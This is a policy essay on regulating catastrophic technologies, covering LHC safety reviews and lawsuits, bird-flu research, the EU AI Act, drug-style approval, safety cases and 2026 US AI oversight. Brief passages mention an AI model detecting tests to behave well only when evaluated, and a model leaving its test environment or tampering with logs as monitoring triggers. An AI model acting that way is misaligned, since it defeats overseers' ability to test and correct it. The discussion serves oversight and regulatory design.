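Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, distrusts the way the case for the LHC's safety developed, though he does not claim that the LHC is dangerous. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that the black holes would evaporate, but the next year a leading theorist cast doubt on evaporation. CERN then commissioned the work on dense stars. The conclusion stayed the same each time the reasons changed, and in 2010 John Ellis, one of the reviewers, told a magazine that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

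This looks worse than it is, because Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument had ruled out each new scenario in turn. The 2008 review kept the argument that black holes would evaporate, contrary to what Johnson implies, and added arguments that would hold even if they didn't. Scientists should do this when someone questions one of their premises. The real weakness is that CERN had not appointed anyone to argue the other side.

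The reviews of the older collider at Brookhaven show what such a person might have caught. The laboratory's committee, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, thought that theory alone excluded any danger, but it also gave the upper limits on the risk that Posner later used. Kent found that the paper's first version described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over the machine's ten-year life as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A separate team at CERN wrote that the collider would be safe for 500 million years, although its figures were consistent with a high probability of disaster within that time. The Brookhaven committee withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent objected. As far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised paper.

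*The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, quotes the physicist Francesco Calogero, who found that most of the colleagues he consulted worried more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Developers who must study hazards should therefore also have to tell the regulator when the study changes.

### The lawsuits against the collider

Opponents of the LHC tried to get the courts to order a better study of its hazards. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identifies the plaintiffs in the American case as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They sued in Hawaii in March 2008 under the National Environmental Policy Act. This law, which applies only to federal agencies, requires the responsible agency to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action"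 that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the expected effects, ways to reduce them and alternatives to the project.

The claim failed because the LHC was not a federal project. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the district court noted that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10 per cent, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The court concluded that it had no jurisdiction and that the debate belonged in the political process. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, joined a brief that the judge considered, but her decision did not depend on the physics.

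The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because he had shown only a speculative fear of harm. Even if that fear had been enough, the court found, the American government's failure to write an impact statement could not cause the harm he feared, the destruction of the Earth, because the government did not control CERN. A ruling in Wagner's favour would also not have stopped the collider, because nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

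European plaintiffs also failed. Wilson reports in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* that Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a claim as unsubstantiated and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving reasons. He argues that the courts could not properly assess the risk because they had no scientific expertise and dismissed the cases before testimony could develop. He also objects that almost all the safety reports came from CERN's own scientists, who had an interest in the outcome.

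The criticism of the courts does not fit the American case well, because even judges trained in physics would have had to dismiss it. The law placed the duty to study hazards on agencies that did not run the machine. The rule on standing is a more serious obstacle, because Wagner needed evidence of a credible threat before he could demand the study that might have supplied it. A better law would place the duty on whoever controls the dangerous step and let an official enforce it without proving a personal injury.

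Wilson is right about the assessors. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth was at a Russian institute. Wilson wants independent assessment to be compulsory for technologies that pose a global risk. But independent experts may be hard to find. CERN says half of the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson describes the other half as their extended network of friends and acquaintances. A regulator could still recruit astrophysicists and statisticians, who can check an argument about cosmic rays and dense stars.

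### Allowing for a flawed argument

An independent assessor can make mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for them. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

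Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk (0.999 × one in a billion). The possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000). The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw.

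The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The CERN team's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 3 in 1,000 chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

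That argument was flawed because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They see no good reason to assume a probability that low without further argument, and conclude that the 2008 review should not be treated as final.

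The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Its proponents admit that people have very little idea what that chance is. Many flaws do not change the conclusion. For example, the Los Alamos report overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, and correcting the mistake made ignition look even less likely. Anyone who puts 1 in 1,000 into the formula is guessing, so the resulting one in a million only illustrates the method and should not be quoted as a finding about any real machine.

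Ord and colleagues argue that the method would not forbid everything, although critics might object that nobody can prove even that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

The formula is a reason to ask for a second argument rather than a more precise estimate from the first. Suppose that two independent arguments each put the risk at one in a billion if sound, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. The arguments must be independent, though, and two teams that both rely on cosmic rays may make the same mistake. Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the assessors into a blue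 team, which tries to judge the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real.

### What AI developers must assess, and when

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny, so correcting them for a possible flaw in the argument makes little difference. But nobody has a calculation for AI like the one for Trinity. In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate, before anyone builds a superintelligent system, the probability that people would lose control of it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", although Compton's own figure may never have been calculated. The physicists at Los Alamos could compare two flows of energy that they understood fairly well. There is no comparable theory of how a much more capable AI system will behave, so a precise answer would mostly reflect the assumptions behind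 it.

A regulator can ask for a study without expecting a precise answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this to the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on and had to rely on judgement. For AI, the most useful evidence so far comes from tests of what a model can do.

The EU AI Act requires such tests for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any risk of large-scale harm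 in the EU. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later.

The Act does not specify a method. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets one out for developers that choose to sign it. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with criteria fixed in advance. Kent also wanted limits fixed in advance, but under the Code the developer sets its own.

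Signatories must finish the full assessment before they place the model on the EU market and must report the results to the Commission's AI Office. During development they must run lighter checks at points they define themselves, such as a certain amount of computing or a new group of users. The most thorough study therefore comes just before release, by which time someone could already have stolen the weights.

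It is unclear whether the Act requires developers to study the hazards of models they use only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet in its guidelines the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and expects risk assessment from then on. A company that uses a powerful model only internally, and never offers it in Europe, could plausibly argue that it has no duty to study the model's hazards. A 2025 California law addresses internal use more directly, requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks it poses.

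In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a developer start studying a model's hazards before training it. The developer would test its existing models and small experimental ones, and use the results to forecast what the full-sized model would be able to do. Worrying results would be a reason to delay the training run or change the plan. The developer would test again during training, so that it could stop if the forecast proved wrong.

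These later tests are essential because the forecasts are unreliable. Developers can use smaller training runs to predict a large model's average error in guessing the next word quite well, but they find it much harder to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as finding a way into a protected computer network. The law should therefore require both the forecast and the later tests. The forecast is still worth having because it is made before the training run. Once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, it has a strong reason to find the result acceptable.

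### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If he is right, a study done before development will miss the hazard, and regulators will be able to do little about what a later study finds.

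The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) shows that an early study can miss a hazard, and that a project may be hard to stop once the hazard is discovered. Physicists did not realise that the LHC might make black holes until 2001, when construction was under way, so even an excellent study in the early 1990s would have missed the danger. By 2008 the machine had cost billions of dollars, and it is hard to imagine CERN's member states abandoning it because of a disputed theoretical paper.

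To deal with the difficulty of controlling a technology early, Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily reverse and watching for signs that they should. A regulator following this advice would ask for a short study at the start and further studies at fixed points, each while stopping is still practical. For instance, a developer could train a model in stages and give a few employees access before the whole company. The most demanding study should come just before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

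The dilemma is also milder for some hazards. For example, people could know that a more contagious bird flu virus would be dangerous without predicting how biology would develop.

### Studies that create the hazard

A harder objection is that studying a hazard may itself be dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Wilson reports that many scientists thought the work necessary to prepare a remedy in case the virus changed naturally, while sceptics feared that the new virus would escape or that somebody malicious would engineer a similar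 one. A blanket order to study the hazard could have required the experiments that the sceptics wanted to stop.

A better rule would start with studies that cannot cause the harm. Scientists can sequence viruses from infected birds, or test a single viral protein on a particle that cannot reproduce. These methods leave some uncertainty about how a complete virus would behave, and advocates of enhancement research cite that uncertainty to justify making enhanced viruses. Before anyone makes one, the regulator should require a separate study of the hazards of the experiment itself.

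In October 2014 the United States government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and commissioned an analysis of their risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began requiring a special review of such projects before funding them.

The estimates available to reviewers differed enormously. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that one laboratory doing this work for one year had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's own estimate was many orders of magnitude lower. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, a very low estimate deserves little weight by itself, because the risk could be much higher if people work less carefully than the estimate assumes.

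AI testers face a smaller version of the same problem. To learn the most help a model could give a terrorist, they may have to remove its safeguards and prompt it for its best answers, which leaves them with a more dangerous model and perhaps usable instructions for a weapon. They can reduce these risks by keeping the altered model on an isolated computer and deleting it afterwards, and by asking it to plan work on a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills.

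## Requiring permission to proceed, and who must prove what

There are four main ways the law can involve a regulator before a project starts. Under a notification rule, the developer only has to tell the regulator what it plans to do. Registration puts the developer or its product on an official list. A licence allows an organisation or a person to do a certain kind of work, while an approval allows one project or product. A regulator can refuse a licence or an approval, but notification and registration usually leave the developer free to go ahead.

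| Requirement | What the regulator finds out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | That a project exists | EU developers tell the Commission about their largest AI models |
| Registration | Who is working, and where | Food factories register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Licence | Whether the applicant is competent | Companies that run nuclear reactors |
| Approval | Whether this project or product is safe enough | New drugs and new designs of airliner |

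An American laboratory must "register" before it may keep the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, but this is really a licence, because officials first inspect the laboratory and check its staff. The laboratory also needs approval for certain experiments, such as making one of these pathogens resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Both checks are useful, because a competent laboratory may propose a reckless experiment, and a careless laboratory may have an accident during routine work.

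### The steps of an approval

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. Many governments make a business pay a fee or fill in a form before it opens, but those rules produce no evidence about safety. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, uses drugs as his main example.

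Drug regulation starts long before a company applies to sell a drug. The company tests a molecule on animals, then gets the FDA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, which makes a bad result harder to hide. The company then submits a very large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data.

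The FDA's own scientists review the dossier under a deadline, and the law must settle what happens if the agency does not act in time. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI in a similar way, the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and if it did not object by then, the company could start selling.

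Reviewers can also ask for more evidence. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey was able to hold up the application without showing that thalidomide was dangerous, because the company had to show that it was safe.

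In 1962 Congress extended the Food and Drug Administration's deadline for reviewing new drugs to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also ended the practice of automatically approving a drug if the agency missed the deadline. A regulator of catastrophic technologies should likewise have to approve a project explicitly before it can proceed, since an overworked office might otherwise let a dangerous one through by missing a deadline.

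A regulator may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a warning label or a further trial. Conditions are often weaker than they look. Carpenter cites a review of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 and submitted another eight for the agency to check. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, so a regulator should get the evidence it most needs before approving the product.

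The last step is withdrawal, in which the regulator cancels an approval because of new evidence. This works for pills, but not for an escaped virus or published model weights.

### Safety cases

Drug reviewers know roughly which tests to ask for, but no standard list of tests exists for a new technology. A regulator could instead require the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required one from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The operator must explain how its platform could kill people and why its precautions are good enough, and may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the argument.

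A safety case starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. Suppose a company claims that offering its AI model to the public will not noticeably raise the chance of a man-made pandemic. Its argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What the regulator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a novice little help in making a dangerous virus | Laboratory trials with novices; written tests | Did the testers try hard to get the model's best work? |
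| If it could help, its safeguards would stop it | Attempts by outside testers to get round them | How much time did the testers have, and who chose them? |
| Nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards | A security audit | Would the defences stop a foreign intelligence service? |

The company could base its case solely on the model lacking the knowledge to help. If the model has that knowledge, the case depends on the safeguards holding and the weights staying secure. If each of those claims has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only about 90 per cent. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a case that depends on many claims, even if each looks fairly safe.

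A hazard that the developer has left out is harder to notice. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who compiled it had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. They had treated the safety case as paperwork. A regulator should pay people to find the hazards that the developer missed.

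### The precautionary principle

Even a good safety case will leave questions that nobody can answer. The precautionary principle holds that such scientific uncertainty about a grave hazard may permit, or require, protective action. Wilson uses three treaties to show how much depends on whether the wording permits action or requires it.

The mildest form of the precautionary principle removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but does not oblige a government to act. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, governments should not put off measures against climate change just because the science is not fully certain.

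Another form allows an exception to a rule. World Trade Organization members may not normally restrict food imports on health grounds without scientific evidence, but they may adopt protective measures when the evidence is too thin to assess the risk. Wilson thinks this is a poor model for global hazards because each country chooses its own level of protection, and an accident in the least strict one could harm all the others.

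The strongest form obliges governments to act. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, countries that are uncertain about a species' status must decide in favour of conserving it. For instance, they must move a species from the most protected list to a less strict one and watch what happens before they can remove it altogether.

Wilson wants a treaty on emerging technologies to make precaution obligatory. A body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, such as swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If there were, every country would have to restrict it until its supporters rebutted the concern. This division of the burden seems sensible, because developers would have to produce evidence only against concerns the experts had found reasonable, rather than disprove every imagined hazard.

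Some of his other suggestions would be hard to apply. For example, he proposes that scientists not synthesise certain deadly viruses until experts can prove that a vaccine would prevent a global disaster, but it is difficult to prove that a vaccine works against a virus nobody has made.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) against the strong form of the precautionary principle, because precautions carry risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power because of the chance of a meltdown may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If uncertainty about harm were enough to forbid an action, the principle would forbid both the reactor and the ban on it, so it would give no guidance.

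One reply is to limit the principle to the worst harms. Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophes, and Wilson borrows his idea that governments should guard against an extremely bad worst case, whatever its probability, if they can do so at modest cost. Defenders also point out that a regulator can lift a ban next year but cannot undo an extinction. This is true, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

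Neither reply works when allowing the work and forbidding it could both lead to catastrophe. An experiment with a flu virus might start a pandemic, or it might lead to a vaccine that stops a natural one. The regulator then has to compare the two risks, however rough the estimates are.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer asks for permission to release a new technology. If it is safe, release will bring benefits worth $100 billion. If it is dangerous, release will cause $100 trillion of damage, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. Call the chance of danger p, the benefit B and the loss L. Approval is worthwhile on average if

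(1 − p)B > pL, which means p < B / (B + L)

With these figures, the break-even chance of danger is 0.1 / 100.1, or about 1 in 1,000. The regulator should refuse permission if the chance is higher.

Before any tests, the regulator estimates that a system has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The required test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 such systems, 1,000 would be dangerous, and 100 of those would pass. Of the 99,000 safe ones, 94,050 would pass. A system that passes therefore has a 100 / 94,150, or 0.106 per cent, chance of being dangerous. That is almost nine-tenths lower than before the test, but the regulator should still refuse permission.

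| Evidence | Chance of danger after a pass | Average result of approval |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% | –$901 billion |
| Test that catches 90% of dangerous systems | 0.106% | –$6 billion |
| The same test, if it never failed a safe system | 0.101% | –$1 billion |
| Test that catches 91% of dangerous systems | 0.096% | +$4 billion |
| Two independent tests that each catch 90% | 0.011% | +$89 billion |

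The decision depends almost entirely on how many dangerous systems the test misses. Eliminating false alarms would not change it, but catching 91 per cent of them instead of 90 would. A second test helps far more, provided it does not miss the same systems. An AI model that could detect testing might behave well in both tests, and the second would then add very little.

Only about 15 per cent of the systems that fail are dangerous, so most refusals would be mistakes. Refusing systems that fail is still worthwhile, because wrongly refusing a safe system costs $100 billion, while wrongly approving a dangerous one costs $100 trillion.

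The regulator also has to know how good the test is. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses few enough dangerous systems, officials would need to see it catch 31 known dangerous systems in a row. If the initial chance of danger were 10 per cent, the test would have to catch more than 99.1 per cent of dangerous systems, and officials would need to see it catch about 350 in a row. Nobody has that many examples of a catastrophic technology. AI researchers can deliberately train harmful models to try the test on, but those may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident.

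The 1 per cent and $100 trillion figures are invented, and a real regulator would have to argue about both. But the example shows why a clean result from one good test may not be enough, even when the technology is probably safe.

### Whether approval would suit AI

Carpenter argues that drug approval depends on conditions that people rarely notice. The product is a specific molecule, and the regulator knows which company is responsible for it. The companies are few enough to supervise, and they can't easily develop or test a drug in secret. The likely harms, such as liver damage, are familiar, and doctors can count how often they occur among thousands of patients.

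Writing in January 2024, Carpenter thought AI met these conditions poorly. Users can cheaply retrain a model by adjusting a small number of added weights, so the regulator has to decide which variants count as new products. It may have too many to examine properly if it includes them all, but a dangerous variant may escape review if it includes only the originals. The company that deploys a model may also not be the one that made it. Carpenter suggests a standard set of tests that officials could adapt to new variants.

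Developers might find it hard to train a leading model in secret, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, which regulators may be able to detect. Carpenter also expects rival companies to monitor each other. If only a few companies can afford to train such models, a regulator could watch them all.

The lack of countable harms is a more serious problem. People can list ways AI might cause a catastrophe, but they have no record from which to estimate the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which experts imagine possible disasters in detail, as armies do in war games, so that they do not assume the worst event so far is the worst possible. He adds that a horrifying scenario alone does not justify the harshest regulation.

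Carpenter thinks governments could still begin with registration and accident reports, and use what they learn to design stricter rules. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. He admits that a gradual approach has a problem, because the worst accidents may leave people unable to recover and apply the lesson.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It argues that AI suits an approval process because there are few leading models and companies develop them in much the same way. It proposes a process copied from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, which would apply to any model whose training will use more than a set amount of computing power.

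The developer first needs a training authorisation. To get one, it must describe the model, give a timetable, forecast how the model's abilities will grow and show that its security measures are in place. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", in which the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release and the developer plans an experiment for each. The developer runs the experiments after training and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of lawful use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

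Putting the first gate before training is the best part of this design, because it also covers models that are stolen or never released. The timing of the certification basis is more doubtful, because the regulator and the developer would negotiate the requirements after the developer had begun to spend heavily, when it would have a strong incentive to argue for easy ones. The regulator could avoid this by setting the main limits before it authorised training and adding to them later if the model proved more capable than forecast.

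The proposal acknowledges its difficulties. A company might use an unapproved model internally, where nobody outside would see it. Researchers do not yet have a complete list of safety requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. Computing power is also a crude guide to danger, because rules based on it may cover harmless models.

The comparison with aviation makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the airliner's design was not to blame. More importantly, the FAA can draw on the experience of millions of flights a year and decades of crash investigations, while the first regulator of advanced AI will have nothing comparable.

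### Delay, capture and the protection of incumbents

Opponents of approval regulation often object first to delay, but we can weigh its cost against the benefit of a review. If the $100 billion of benefits in the worked example would arrive evenly over ten years, and a 45-day wait simply loses 45 days' worth, the wait costs $1.2 billion. The review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by more than about 1 in 80,000, which a serious review could plausibly do but a formality would not.

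Deadlines can keep a regulator from delaying, but they will not make approval cheap. Carpenter notes that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. The experiments also produce information that other companies and researchers can use, so some of this money is well spent even when the product turns out to be safe.

A worse problem is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about new flight-control software. The case involved deception as well as capture, but an agency is easy to deceive when it relies on a company's staff for its checks.

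AI regulators could easily end up in the same position, because most of the experts work for the developers. There are few leading companies, which makes them easier to watch, but officials would deal with the same few people every month and might hope to work for them later. To guard against this, the regulator can pay its own experts properly, publish the reasons for its decisions and use outside testers whom the developer did not choose. *Certified Safe* adds legal protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures is certain to prevent capture, and a captured regulator may be worse than none if the public trusts its approvals.

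Repeated dealings with a regulator give a company a reason to behave well. Carpenter observes that a drug company does so in front of the FDA because its future profits depend on drugs the agency has yet to approve. A large AI developer would have the same motive. A small company with a single model, or one close to bankruptcy, would have less to lose by cheating.

Requiring approval can also protect established companies from competition. If the process costs $20 million, it adds 20 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 2 per cent to that of a $1 billion run. Large companies may even welcome such rules. A computing threshold helps by exempting most small developers, and a regulator could charge fees in proportion to an applicant's revenue. But it should hold small companies to the same safety standard, because a pathogen that comes from a small company is just as contagious.

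### American practice in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, but ten days later his government forced a company to withdraw two models.

The order followed an announcement in April that Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, posed serious cybersecurity risks. A draft in May would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some people in the industry wanted to cut the period to 14 days. Lawfare, a legal website, reports that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

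The final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) cites a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". On paper, then, the order was weaker than even a notification rule, because a developer could decline to take part.

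On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable, the version open to the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The article objected that officials had used no formal test and had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. The models returned on 1 July.

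By then OpenAI had run into similar trouble. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description is fair, since the government has shown that it can stop a release despite the order's disclaimers. But the system lacks most of the steps that make approval useful. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. A developer that has not seen the framework can hardly prove that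 its model complies with it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian writer Adam Thierer suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the "almost vibes-based system" on a lack of preparation and expert staff. Kristian Stout had warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that even a voluntary process could favour incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

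The government could reasonably keep the hacking tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish the deadline and a way to appeal without helping attackers.

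Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, and for independent evaluation of models before companies use them internally or release them. On 29 September, the day the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a bill with some of these features. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

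The bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. Access alone would not let the board block a release, so its power over releases would depend mainly on its standards and how it enforced them. The 45-day requirement also would not limit a company's internal use of a model before release.

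Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz did so. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and warned about competition with China. His worry about concentrated authority is easier to understand after June, when the Commerce Department removed two models without a published standard. But the bill would at least have replaced that discretion with written standards. Judges could have checked whether the board had followed them, though few courts could have weighed the scientific evidence within 45 days.

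Not all Republicans objected. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, called the same day for compulsory testing before release, on national security grounds. Cruz said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks, and Warner promised to keep pushing his. For now the binding American rules come mainly from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

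## Requiring continuous monitoring and incident reports

A regulator approving a project judges it at a single point in time. Afterwards, staff may cut corners, the system may behave in ways no test revealed, or customers may find a use nobody had considered. Continuous monitoring means collecting safety evidence for as long as the work or the product lasts. Once a product is on sale, regulators call this post-market monitoring.

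Monitoring should cover the developer's conduct, the system's behaviour, its users and its effects in the world. For an AI model, the arrangements might look like this.

| What to watch | Who collects the data | Who sees it | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's conduct | Inspectors, auditors and employees | The regulator, with a summary for the public | Staff skip a required test or switch off a safeguard without permission |
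| The system's behaviour | The developer, through automatic logs | The developer's safety staff, and the regulator on request | A model leaves its test environment or tampers with its logs |
| Users | The company that runs the model for customers | A few company staff, and the police in serious cases | Somebody keeps asking for help with a weapon |
| Effects in the world | Doctors, victims and security firms | The regulator and usually the public | Several similar injuries or attacks appear |

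The developer holds most of this data, and a regulator can't ask about things it doesn't know about. Monitoring therefore needs both inspectors who can look for themselves and a rule that the developer must report certain events without being asked.

### Inspectors on the premises

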